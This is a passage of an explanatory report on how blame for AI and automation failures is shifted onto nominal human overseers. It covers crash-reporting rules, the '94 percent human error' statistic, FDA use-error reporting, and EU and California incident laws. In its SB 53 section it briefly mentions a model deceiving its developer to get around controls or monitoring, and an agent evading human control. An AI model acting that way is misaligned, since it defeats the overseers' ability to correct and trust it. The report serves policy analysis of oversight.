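Experiments provide evidence that people use AI to avoid responsibility. In one, researchers presented the same document to more than 1,200 managers as the work of a human, an AI tool or an AI "employee". Managers who thought an AI employee had written it took less of the blame for errors, put more on the AI, and were more likely to ask a colleague to check the work, according to Fortune (2026). BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that calling the AI an employee led managers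 to find 18 percent fewer errors and lowered their own accountability by 9 percentage points. In an experiment by Alex Chan, described in *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026), participants decided on real $10,000 loans with an AI's help and tended to avoid examining the AI's reasons when these made them morally uncomfortable.

Making people accountable can also improve their work. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) cites research in which automation bias fell when participants had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

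Critics reply that a company can too easily name an employee who had little power over the agent, making her a crumple zone before anything has gone wrong. SmarterArticles notes that the survey article also recommended sharing responsibility among developers, the companies that deploy agents and the people who decide how to use them. Putting one name on a form is much easier than sharing responsibility this way, and a court or a newspaper will look for that name first. Medsker and Virmani (2026) add in *The accountability vacuum* that agents act faster than people can intervene.

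The supporters' evidence comes from people who could correct the errors. BCG's managers had the document in front of them and could read it more carefully. Accountability can't make a loan consultant more careful about a decision she has no power to change, and at the German bank it led consultants to invent reasons. Naming an owner is therefore likely to help when she can check and correct the agent, and to do harm otherwise. Researchers could test this by comparing similar teams with and without named owners, recording how many errors each team caught and whom the company blamed for the rest.

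Part of the dispute also comes from different senses of the word "accountable". A company can name someone to take complaints, find out what happened and get it fixed without deciding in advance that she is at fault whenever the agent fails. Supporters mostly need someone to do this work, while critics mostly fear that she will be blamed automatically.

### What would make the role fair

A person can fairly be held responsible for an AI agent only if they have the authority to stop it, narrow its permissions and refuse to deploy it, without having to defend every refusal to colleagues. At Amazon, for example, the person responsible for Kiro's deletions would also set its deletion permissions.

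The owner also needs to know what the agent did and when its output is likely to be wrong. A radiologist in Lee and colleagues' study wanted software to warn him when a scan differed from its training data. The owner needs tests and records that don't depend on the agent's account of itself. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports a study of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. The study found that AI systems that explain their reasoning may lead people to worse decisions than systems that only give a recommendation. Lasser-Chere and colleagues note that an agent's critique of its own work comes from the same process as the work, so it can't serve as independent evidence.

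A senior engineer who must approve code written by AI agents may not have enough time to check it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, people who caught a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, including repairs. At that pace, an engineer who spent all of an eight-hour day on reviews could finish 44. If agents sent her 200 changes, she would have less than two and a half minutes for each. Real changes vary in size, and a review without repairs could be quicker, so a company that requires senior sign-off should do this calculation with its own figures. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people already rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether".

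No one can approve each step of an agent that acts within seconds. The agent's owner can fairly be held responsible for the limits she set and how she responded to warnings, but not for every action. If she couldn't set the limits, the company should name as responsible the manager who decided to run the agent that way, which at the insurer would be whoever chose the eight seconds.

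## How incident records turn automated failures into human error

If a company has named an employee to answer for an AI agent and the agent fails, whoever fills in the incident report already has a name to enter. Regulators and researchers later count such reports to judge how much harm a technology does. They can miss a harm that AI helped cause if nobody reports it, if the report doesn't mention the automation, if the form lists a person's mistake as the cause, or if the published totals allow only one cause per event.

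A crash in Texas could have been left out of the records at any of these points. At about 9:50 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E on Interstate 10 in San Antonio hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel. The NTSB (2026) found no record that the driver or the system had braked or steered just before impact.

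Ford had a legal duty to report such crashes. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, as Consumer Reports (2026) pointed out in comments to the regulator. Eight days after that crash, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary car in Philadelphia, and two people died. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when federal investigators contacted the company. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed the program to detect crashes.

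### Crashes that never reach the regulator

Ford's duty comes from an order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, first issued in 2021. The order covers self-driving cars, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers partly automated ("Level 2") cars, such as a Ford with BlueCruise or a Tesla with Autopilot, which a human must supervise throughout.

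A company's duty to report a crash under the order doesn't depend on who was at fault, so Ford could not have left out the San Antonio crash by blaming the driver. A company must report once it has "notice" from any source, including a news story or a customer's complaint, even if it has not verified the facts. A car can count as involved without touching anything if someone alleges that its braking or steering contributed to another vehicle's collision.

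But a company can't report a crash it doesn't know about. Most partly automated cars belong to private owners, and NHTSA warns in *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where it publishes the data, that a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it. Even then, the owner may not mention that the system was on. A manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data will report more crashes than one whose cars don't, so it may look more dangerous. Tesla's cars send back a lot of data, yet when NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it noted that Tesla mostly received data from crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed. Airbags deploy in only about 18 percent of the crashes that police record.

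In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new partly automated cars to notify their makers of reportable crashes. Consumer Reports wanted any company able to monitor its cars to have a duty to look for crashes. NHTSA replied in May that its definition of notice already covered information from any source, and it kept the definition (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2026). That reply doesn't address Consumer Reports' concern about companies that don't look for crashes, because the definition settles only what a company must do once it knows about one.

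The current version of the order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It gives companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes and no longer requires reports of some less serious ones. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describe the earlier rules.

| Crash | Before June 16, 2025 | Since then |
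|---|---|---|
| Partly automated car: someone dies or goes to a hospital, or an airbag deploys | Report | Report |
| Partly automated car: a vehicle needs towing, with no other trigger | Report | No report |
| Self-driving car: a vehicle needs towing | Report | Report |
| Self-driving car hits something, with damage of $1,000 or less | Report | Report |
| Another vehicle hits a self-driving car, with damage of $1,000 or less and no other trigger | Report | No report |

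State officials who license drivers and register vehicles object to the last change. AAMVA's *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026) call it an "at-fault filter" because it excludes minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the self-driving car. A self-driving car that fails to avoid another driver's foreseeable mistake may have a fault in how it detects or responds to traffic. NHTSA concedes that automation can contribute to a crash even when the car is stopped, but answers that the more serious of these crashes still require a report, and that the thousands of reports it has read since 2021 suggest minor ones rarely give it anything to act on.

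Between 2015 and 2017, Google published the accident record of its self-driving test cars. Elish recounts that human drivers were held to be at fault in all but one of the accidents, yet a surprising number were rear-end collisions. An investigator could probably learn very little from one such collision, but might learn something from many. The stop-and-go streets of Palo Alto may explain the pattern, or the cars may have been slower or more cautious than the drivers behind them expected. Elish suggests that the drivers behind became the moral crumple zone, taking responsibility for a miscommunication between two vehicles.

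The drivers who hit these cars from behind had more control than most of the people in Elish's other cases, since they chose how much distance to leave, and the usual presumption that they are at fault is sensible. But even if fault is recorded correctly for every crash, a log can hide that a certain kind of car gets hit unusually often. A researcher could check by comparing that car's rear-end collisions per mile with those of ordinary cars on the same streets. The federal data don't allow this comparison because the order doesn't require companies to report miles driven. Since June 2025, companies also haven't had to report the lightest of these collisions.

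### Less than a second before impact

A crash that gets reported may still look like an ordinary one. In June 2022, NHTSA described 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had run into emergency vehicles or the scenes of earlier accidents. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. A form that recorded only who was driving at the moment of the crash would therefore typically name the human, although the average driver in the takeover studies needed longer than that to respond.

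The finding doesn't show that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off so that the driver would take the blame, though it led some people to suspect this. A system may have ordinary reasons to hand back control when it can no longer handle the situation, and Tesla's published statistics count a crash as involving Autopilot if the system was on within five seconds of impact. The finding doesn't clear the drivers either, because where video was available, they could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact.

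NHTSA's order uses a much wider window. A crash counts if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it began, or if the driver tried to switch the system on in that time and it didn't engage. In 2026 the agency kept the 30 seconds to allow for the handover between car and driver and for "mode confusion", when a driver is unsure which of them is driving. Thirty seconds would cover even the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator. It also includes crashes that have nothing to do with automation, such as one in which a driver switches the system off, drives normally for 25 seconds and runs a red light. An entry in NHTSA's data is evidence that automation was in use shortly before a crash, but it doesn't establish that the automation contributed.

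American manufacturers also file quarterly "early warning" reports on certain deaths and injuries, but these reports don't identify cars with automated systems. No federal rule requires partly automated cars to record how the automation was behaving in a crash. Without such data, according to the NTSB, regulators, investigators and the police can't get critical information. An officer at the roadside in San Antonio could see a Ford and a Honda and question the surviving driver, but she could not have told from the wreckage whether BlueCruise was on.

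NHTSA found that some companies that reported automation under earlier versions of its order misclassified it, listing partly automated systems as self-driving or self-driving systems as partly automated. This matters for blame because only a partly automated car always has a driver whose job is to supervise it.

Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the system, whether it was operating in the conditions it was built for, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports objects most to withholding the written account, because researchers may have no other way to learn how a crash happened. When the account is withheld, NHTSA's investigators can still read it in full, but outsiders can't use it to check the agency's conclusions.

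### The 94 percent figure

If the report on the San Antonio crash had only one box for the cause, whoever filled it in would have to leave out most of the possible causes. The Honda had stopped in a traffic lane, and another driver who avoided it told investigators that neither its tail lights nor its hazard lights were working, according to Newsday. Investigators suspected that the Honda's driver was impaired, KVIA reported. Neither the Ford's driver nor BlueCruise braked. The NTSB found that the system meant to monitor the driver's attention could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held up in the driver's line of sight to the road.

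For years, American officials and companies repeated that human error causes 94 percent of serious crashes. The number comes from totaling such boxes in a survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. The results appear in NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2018), which updates a 2015 fact sheet. For each crash, researchers normally recorded one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the collision happen, which was often the last in a chain of failures. They assigned it to a driver in 94 percent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 percent and to the environment, such as a slick road, in another 2 percent. The rest were unknown.

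The fact sheet repeatedly warns that a critical reason is neither the cause of a crash nor a finding of fault. The last failure before a crash can easily be a driver braking too late, even when the bend is badly designed and the car's brakes are worn. The survey was also much more likely to detect drivers' mistakes than cars' defects, because the researchers only looked over the outside of the vehicles. They also left out every crash between midnight and 6 a.m., which would have excluded the one in Philadelphia.

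Despite its own warning, NHTSA wrote on a web page about automated vehicles, quoted by Vice, that it was a "tragic fact" that 94 percent of serious crashes are due to human error, and it based the vehicles' potential to save lives on that figure. In January 2022, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told the Associated Press that the figure was misleading and that the Transportation Department should stop using it, as reported in Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. NHTSA removed it from its materials within days, according to Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022), but it has persisted elsewhere. A Maine resident attached the fact sheet to a letter asking legislators to abolish vehicle inspections. He argued that only 2 percent of accidents were due to the condition of the vehicle, but the survey he relied on had inspected hardly any vehicles.

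Few cars of the mid-2000s had much automation to fail, so the figure doesn't show that automation failures were coded as human error. It matters for later records because of the rule behind it, which was to record the last failure. A partly automated car relies on its driver to catch the system's mistakes. If she misses one, her failure usually comes after the system's, so a form that follows this rule will record hers. In the survey's terms, a driver who wasn't watching when BlueCruise failed to brake would have made a "recognition error", the largest category of driver mistakes.

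Homendy (2026) went further in a statement on an aviation accident, saying that human error in a complex system "isn't a cause; it's a consequence". This is too sweeping. Pennsylvania prosecutors charged the driver in the Philadelphia crash with homicide while driving under the influence, and if the charge is true, the driver's drinking was a cause by any ordinary standard. Ford also fairly stressed to CNN that the NTSB found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. A record that allowed several causes could include both points along with the NTSB's criticism of how Ford monitored drivers.

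### What Chinese newspapers recorded and the police did not

China's official crash statistics have no field for driver assistance. The police enter a single cause for each crash, and they attribute more than 99 percent of crashes to human factors. For *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead used a platform that gathers online crash reports from some 37,000 websites and social media accounts, and they used an AI model to extract the details. They found 4,669 crashes between January 2015 and August 2025 in which a driver was using assistance with steering, speed or both, and 324,869 other crashes.

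Among reports that gave the relevant information, distraction was listed in 28.7 percent of the assisted-driving crashes and 9.8 percent of the others. Fatigue was also more common in the assisted-driving crashes, at 18.5 percent compared with 12.1 percent, so drivers using assistance appear to behave worse.

This gap has several possible explanations. Assistance may encourage drivers to look away, which would fit the experiments on complacency. If so, a police officer who lists "distraction" as the only cause is correct but leaves out the reason for the distraction. Drivers may also use assistance mainly on long night drives, when people get tired and bored anyway. In the reports, 65.3 percent of assisted-driving crashes happened at night, compared with 29.1 percent of the others. Or journalists may like stories about people who trusted their car too much, a possibility Zhao and colleagues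 mention. They also note that studies of test fleets, whose drivers are trained professionals, put distraction at 10 to 15 percent.

The data are not enough to choose between these possibilities. News outlets favor severe and unusual crashes, many reports lacked basic details, and the people involved may have told reporters whatever protected them from liability. Nobody knows how far the cars had traveled with assistance on, so the study gives no crash rates. It also can't establish whether the assistance caused any of the crashes. Zhao and colleagues advise treating the factors as "narrative clues", which seems right.

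The study is more useful as evidence of how forms affect which causes are recorded. Journalists, who don't have to fill in a form, gave two or more contributing factors in 20.3 percent of the assisted-driving crashes and 16.3 percent of the rest. The police method cannot produce such a figure. The number of assisted-driving crashes the newspapers missed is harder to estimate, because a crash was counted in the comparison group if the report didn't mention the assistance. Only 1.4 percent of all the crashes in the collection were reported as involving a system in use, although Chinese consumers bought 20.4 million cars with such systems in 2024 alone. Much of that gap must be genuine, because most of those cars are new and drivers often leave the systems off, but some reports probably left out systems that were on.

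### "Use error" and software that a doctor can check

American hospitals and device manufacturers must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could do so if they happened again. The regulation expressly counts user error as one way a device can contribute, so a hospital can't leave out an event just because it blames a radiologist.

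The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors calls such mistakes "use errors". A use error is an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected and leads to a result the user didn't expect. The result must be one that did or could cause harm, and device failure must not be its only cause. The term is more generous than "user error", since a confusing screen can cause a use error and the guidance recommends that manufacturers design such screens out. But the standard for the user's conduct is still what the manufacturer expected. If the manufacturer of a program that flags brain bleeds expects radiologists to read every scan as carefully as they would without it, then a radiologist who reads less carefully after the program flags nothing has committed a use error. The experiment by Taib and colleagues suggests that many readers do this.

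Suppose the software and the radiologist both miss a bleed, and the patient dies. The hospital's reviewers look at the scan, see the bleed and treat the miss as an ordinary oversight. The rules let them file nothing if someone with medical expertise could reasonably conclude that the device played no part. If they do file a report, they may call it a use error. The software may not have malfunctioned, because a program that its manufacturer advertises as catching 95 percent of bleeds is expected to miss some. A researcher who later searches the FDA's reports for malfunctions of AI products will not find this death.

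These rules don't cover some clinical decision support software, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded it from the definition of a medical device. To qualify for the exclusion, software must not analyze medical images or signals, so the program for brain bleeds doesn't qualify. It must also give information or recommendations to a health professional and let her independently review the basis for them, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. A program that suggests a drug dose from a patient's records and shows its reasons could qualify. If it does, nobody has to file a device report when following its suggestion harms a patient, though a hospital may still keep its own records.

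Congress sensibly wanted to avoid regulating an electronic reference book like a pacemaker. But the exclusion depends on what the software is intended to let a doctor do, even if she has no time to do it. A doctor who has two minutes per patient and accepts every dose supervises the software in name only, yet her theoretical ability to check it has taken the product out of the FDA's reports before any patient is harmed.

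### More harm, same count

This example uses invented figures to show how miscoding could distort a trend. In the first year, AI contributes to 200 harms, and a nominal supervisor is present in 80 percent of them. Each incident form has room for only one cause, and the people who fill in the forms code 70 percent of the supervised cases as human error. A few years later, AI contributes to 300 harms, more companies have put a human in the loop, and the people filling in the forms are slightly more likely to blame that human.

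| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Harms to which AI contributed | 200 | 300 |
| With a nominal supervisor | 80% (160) | 95% (285) |
| Of those, coded as human error | 70% (112) | 75% (about 214) |
| Left in the record as AI | 88 | About 86 |

The harms have risen by half, and the number in the record has fallen slightly. In general, if *N* is the number of harms, *s* the share with a nominal supervisor and *c* the share of those that people code as human error, then

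harms recorded as AI = *N* × (1 − *s* × *c*).

The spread of supervisors reduces the later count more than the change in coding does. If the supervised share had stayed at 80 percent while the coding changed, the later count would have been 120. If the coding had stayed at 70 percent while the supervised share rose to 95 percent, it would have been about 100. A regulator could therefore see the count level off after companies add human reviewers and conclude that the reviewers were preventing harm, when they were mainly changing how people recorded it.

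The example depends on people being able to tick only one box per form. If they could tick both "human error" and "AI", and did so accurately, the record would show 200 harms and then 300, whether or not anyone blamed the supervisors.

### When AI gets too much of the blame

Records can also wrongly blame automation for a human error. In April 2021 a Tesla hit a tree in Spring, Texas, and burned, killing two men. A local official said that nobody had been in the driver's seat, and news outlets around the world reported it as a driverless car crash. Almost two years later, federal investigators established that the owner had been at the wheel and pressing the accelerator, on a road where Autopilot's steering wasn't available. They attributed the crash to his speed and to alcohol. Their findings got far less attention than the original story.

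Databases of AI incidents are exposed to this error because they draw heavily on the news. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, collects reports of harm or near-harm in which someone has implicated an AI system. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that scans news articles automatically. Both record a harm when someone has publicly linked it to AI. The Amazon outage became news because four people told a newspaper about the coding agent. The insurer's false letter, recorded as "reviewer error" in an internal file, would reach neither database. As journalists become more interested in AI, the databases will record more incidents even if the amount of harm stays the same.

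The two errors can cancel out. Suppose that, in the invented example, people wrongly attribute 10 harms to AI in the first year and 60 in the later one. The totals become 98 and about 146, an increase of roughly half, which matches the true increase. But most of the increase would come from misattributed cases, and an engineer who studied those cases would learn little about how AI fails.

### Observed errors and inferred ones

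Some flaws in these records are well documented. Ford did not know about two fatal crashes that it had to report, companies listed the wrong type of automation, and NHTSA misused its own statistic for years. These examples show that events go missing from records and that people misread totals, but none is a case in which AI failed and someone entered "human error" instead.

The NTSB's report on the Uber crash comes closest to turning an automated failure into human error. It left the software's failures out of the probable cause but described them in full elsewhere. The deletion of a reference to AI from Amazon's briefing note might be a clearer case, if the reference was accurate.

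The claim that many such cases exist is an inference from forms with one box for the cause, rules that favor the last failure, and experiments in which people blamed a machine less when a human had also failed. Each of these makes miscoding likely, but none of them measures how common it is, and the 70 and 75 percent in the worked example could be far too high.

A study measuring how often automated failures are recorded as human error would not be hard to design. Investigators would take a random sample of events coded as human error where an automated system was available, and recode them from the system's logs without seeing the original entry. They would do the same with a sample coded as AI error, to catch the opposite mistake. Hospitals and software companies could start now, since their systems usually keep logs. Studying cars would take longer, because many partly automated cars on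 American roads don't record enough to show what the system was doing.

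## Laws and safety rules that depend on who is found at fault

Miscoding an incident does more damage when a legal duty depends on the code. Under an attribution-dependent policy, duties begin only once a harm has been traced to an AI system. Suppose a regulator applied such a policy to the insurer with the eight-second review limit. After five harms caused by AI in a year, the insurer would have to report them, admit inspectors and switch the system off until it was fixed. If five false letters harm five customers and the insurer records each case as "reviewer error", its count of AI harms stays at zero and none of these duties begin. The inspectors who might have noticed the eight-second limit never come, so nobody corrects the five entries.

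Some safety rules apply without a finding of what caused a harm. A regulator can require tests before a product goes on sale, or a report whenever a certain kind of event happens. Under NHTSA's crash order, for example, the automation only has to have been on in the 30 seconds before the crash. These rules create a lot of paperwork about products that weren't at fault, so lawmakers have a fair reason to focus on harms that AI helped cause. Under that narrower kind of rule, however, someone has to decide what the cause was, and the rule's wording determines how much an operator's mistake matters.

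| Rule | What starts the duty | Would a finding of operator error stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | A high-risk AI system directly or indirectly leads to serious harm | Only if the error was unexpected, under draft guidance |
| California SB 53, harm from a model's cyberattack or crime | A catastrophe, with no meaningful human oversight of the model | Possibly, if someone was overseeing the model |
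| California SB 53, loss of control | Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | Possibly, if someone could have stopped the model |
| California SB 53, deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls, and this raises the risk of catastrophe | No |
| NHTSA crash order | A serious crash soon after automation was on | No |
| FDA device reports | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | No, but a hospital can file nothing if a medical expert could reasonably rule the device out |

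### What the EU counts as a serious incident

Under the EU's AI Act, the company that develops a high-risk AI system (the provider) must report serious incidents to national authorities. The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" an outcome such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Because the definition includes indirect causes, it can cover cases where a human's action came between the system and the harm.

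According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link, and within ten days.

Suppose an ambulance service uses software to rank emergency calls, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. The software ranks a man having a stroke as low priority. A dispatcher with 20 calls waiting accepts the ranking, and he dies before an ambulance arrives. The service's review concludes that she should have noticed his slurred speech.

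The dispatcher's mistake would probably not remove the duty to report. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have happened in the same form without it. In one of its examples, which is almost the same as the dispatcher's case, an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk, so a doctor misses a condition she would otherwise have found easily.

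The draft then narrows the rule so that an indirect cause counts only if people used the system as intended, or misused it in a foreseeable way, and the incident was not due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". A software company that wants to avoid filing a report could call the dispatcher's error unexpected. That argument is weak, because Article 14 of the same Act requires providers to help operators stay aware of automation bias, so the lawmakers plainly expected people to accept wrong advice. But the company decides first whether to report, and if it doesn't, the authorities may never learn that there was a case to review. A final version of the guidance may word the exception differently.

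The provider also has to learn about the death. The Act requires the organization using the system (the deployer) to inform the provider, within 24 hours under the draft, but an ambulance service that has already blamed its dispatcher may see no reason to report the death.

Many of the best-known crumple-zone cases would fall outside this reporting duty wherever they happened, because aircraft and cars come under their own safety laws. Under the AI Act, the provider of an AI medical device has to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law. Other harms are reported to the medical device regulators, whose definition of an incident includes use error "due to ergonomic features". It is unclear whether that covers a radiologist who reads a scan less carefully because the software flagged nothing.

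In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the amendment left the general start date of August 2, 2026 unchanged. The reporting duty was not postponed, so it formally applies now. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and emergency calls, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those rules start, the reporting duty has little or nothing to apply to. The deployer's duty to pass on news of an incident is also postponed.

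Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, filing such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This helps a little, because a company that fears its report will be treated as an admission has more reason to blame the incident on someone else.

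### California's critical safety incidents

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, targets much larger harms. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of incident.

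Two of them leave little room for blaming an operator. One is unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, that results in death or injury. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. This second case doesn't require any harm, so the developer doesn't have to trace harm to a cause.

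The third kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", in which the model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

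The oversight clause makes sense when a thief directs a model step by step, because the thief is the main problem and ordinary criminal law covers him. But suppose an AI agent drains a billion dollars from bank accounts while an employee approves its transfers in batches of a thousand. The developer could argue that she was supervising the agent. SB 53 does not define "meaningful", and if her nominal supervision counts, the developer would not have to report the incident under this clause.

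SB 53 also doesn't define "loss of control", although its fourth kind of incident is a loss of control that causes death or injury. A developer could argue that nobody had lost control of a model if an employee had the power to stop it. The better reading is that the power to stop a model isn't control if nobody could have known in time to use it.

In practice, far more incidents will fail to qualify as critical safety incidents because the harm was too small than because of any argument about operators. The Medicare breach by OpenAI's agent, for example, probably didn't qualify, because nobody reported a death or anything close to a billion dollars in damage.

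Outsiders will find it hard to check how developers apply these definitions, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027. But members of the public can also report incidents, so the state does not depend entirely on the developer's view of the cause.

### How a duty of oversight creates someone to blame

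Article 14 of the EU Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

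Suppose these requirements applied to the insurer's letters. The software company could supply a manual, a warning about automation bias, a guide to the output, a reject button and a stop button. The insurer could then give its employee eight seconds to review each letter, because the requirements don't include enough time. A strict regulator could rightly object that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" in eight seconds, and that deployers must also give their overseers the necessary support. But the regulator may act only after the man has received his bill, if it acts at all. By then the insurer has documents showing that a trained employee had been warned about automation bias and could have stopped the system, which makes her look more to blame than if the law had required no overseer.

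For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, the Act generally requires two people with suitable competence, training and authority to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second person may catch a mistake the first one missed, but if both miss it, both can be blamed.

Article 14 takes effect on the same postponed dates as the other high-risk rules, so there are no cases yet. Companies can't avoid it by pointing out that a human is already involved. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, a system can be high-risk even with human involvement, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

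### Critics and defenders of the human in the loop

Ben Green objected to such mandates in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). Crick (2026) summarizes the argument in *Human rights in the loop*. Green reviewed 41 policies and found that they often rely on people for kinds of oversight that evidence suggests people can't do reliably. The policies may therefore give false reassurance about flawed algorithms. Green proposes shifting the burden of proof so that, before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify it and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

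Another problem, according to Crootof, Kaminski and Price, is that lawmakers often don't specify what the human is for. The person might be there to correct errors, to justify decisions to the people they affect, to slow the process down, or to be held accountable. An employee needs time and information to correct errors, but can be held accountable without either. If a law doesn't state which role it means, a company can fill only the cheapest one and claim to have filled the others.

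In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a similar view in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, writing that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful involvement. A reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. By these standards the insurer's employee does not provide meaningful oversight. The committee recommended an AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body. The government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

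The case for oversight is that people catch some failures that nothing else does. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most of the silent defects, but without them every defect would have gone through. Gaube and colleagues defend oversight as a way to reduce risks that technical safeguards can't remove, but they also warn about overseers who are responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. They want to spread the work over several layers. A radiologist might correct one report, a developer might watch for a decline in accuracy over many scans, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to have the model retrained, so the radiologist would not be the only person responsible for noticing failures.

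They also judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Green's proposal requires the same kind of evidence, so both sides could accept a law that let a company count a human as a safeguard only after a test had shown that people in that position catch enough errors. The insurer could run such a test cheaply by slipping letters it knows are false into the queue.

Nobody can check an AI agent's steps one by one, so Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose doing much of the oversight before the agent acts. In their example, the head of a research group uses an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. She sets rules in advance, including when the agent must ask her, then inspects its logs and revises the rules. If something goes wrong, she has to answer for it even if she was not at fault, because she had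 the chance to take precautions.

That reasoning doesn't extend to an employee who had no say in the rules. Baum and colleagues also separate the ways such oversight can fail. The rules may be badly chosen, the system may translate them wrongly or not follow them, or the later inspection may miss the problem. Each failure is a reason to look for responsibility in a different place, whereas a finding of "user error" limits the search to the user.

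### What each remedy changes

Lawmakers have begun to change who is legally responsible for automated systems. Some reforms affect criminal charges, some affect compensation, and others affect the evidence and findings that later judgments rely on.

| Remedy | What it changes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Who can be prosecuted for how a self-driving car drives | Passed; the government planned to implement it fully in the second half of 2027 |
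| California AB 316 | Bars the defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| California notices to makers of driverless cars | Who receives the notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law | In force since July 1, 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Who must pay when a software defect and a person's mistake both contribute | Covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026 |
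| Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions | How courts divide fault in some discrimination cases | Due to start on January 1, 2027 |
| No-blame investigation | What investigators look for | Long established in aviation, with no general equivalent for AI |
| Logs of what the operator could see | What evidence investigators have | EU logging rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 |

The British law protects operators the most. While an authorized self-driving feature is on, the person at the wheel, called the "user-in-charge", can't be convicted of an offense because of how the car drives. The company behind the feature is accountable to the regulator instead. The user is still responsible for matters such as insurance, and must take over when the car signals them to.

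This immunity covers only cars that regulators have approved to drive without a human watching the road. It would not have protected Vasquez or the Tesla drivers, whose job was to watch. The immunity also ends shortly after the car asks the user to take over. Some drivers take over far more slowly than others, so if regulators approve a period that suits only quick drivers, slower ones could become crumple zones at the handover, much as pilots did when guidance gave them three seconds to correct an autopilot.

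A police officer in California who stops a driverless car has nobody to ticket, but can now issue a notice to the manufacturer. The notice puts the violation on record under the company's name.

AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It doesn't protect operators from blame, because companies may still argue that another person was at fault. If a developer's agent deletes a customer's database, the developer can't argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that the customer's engineer set the permissions too broadly.

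### Who pays the victim

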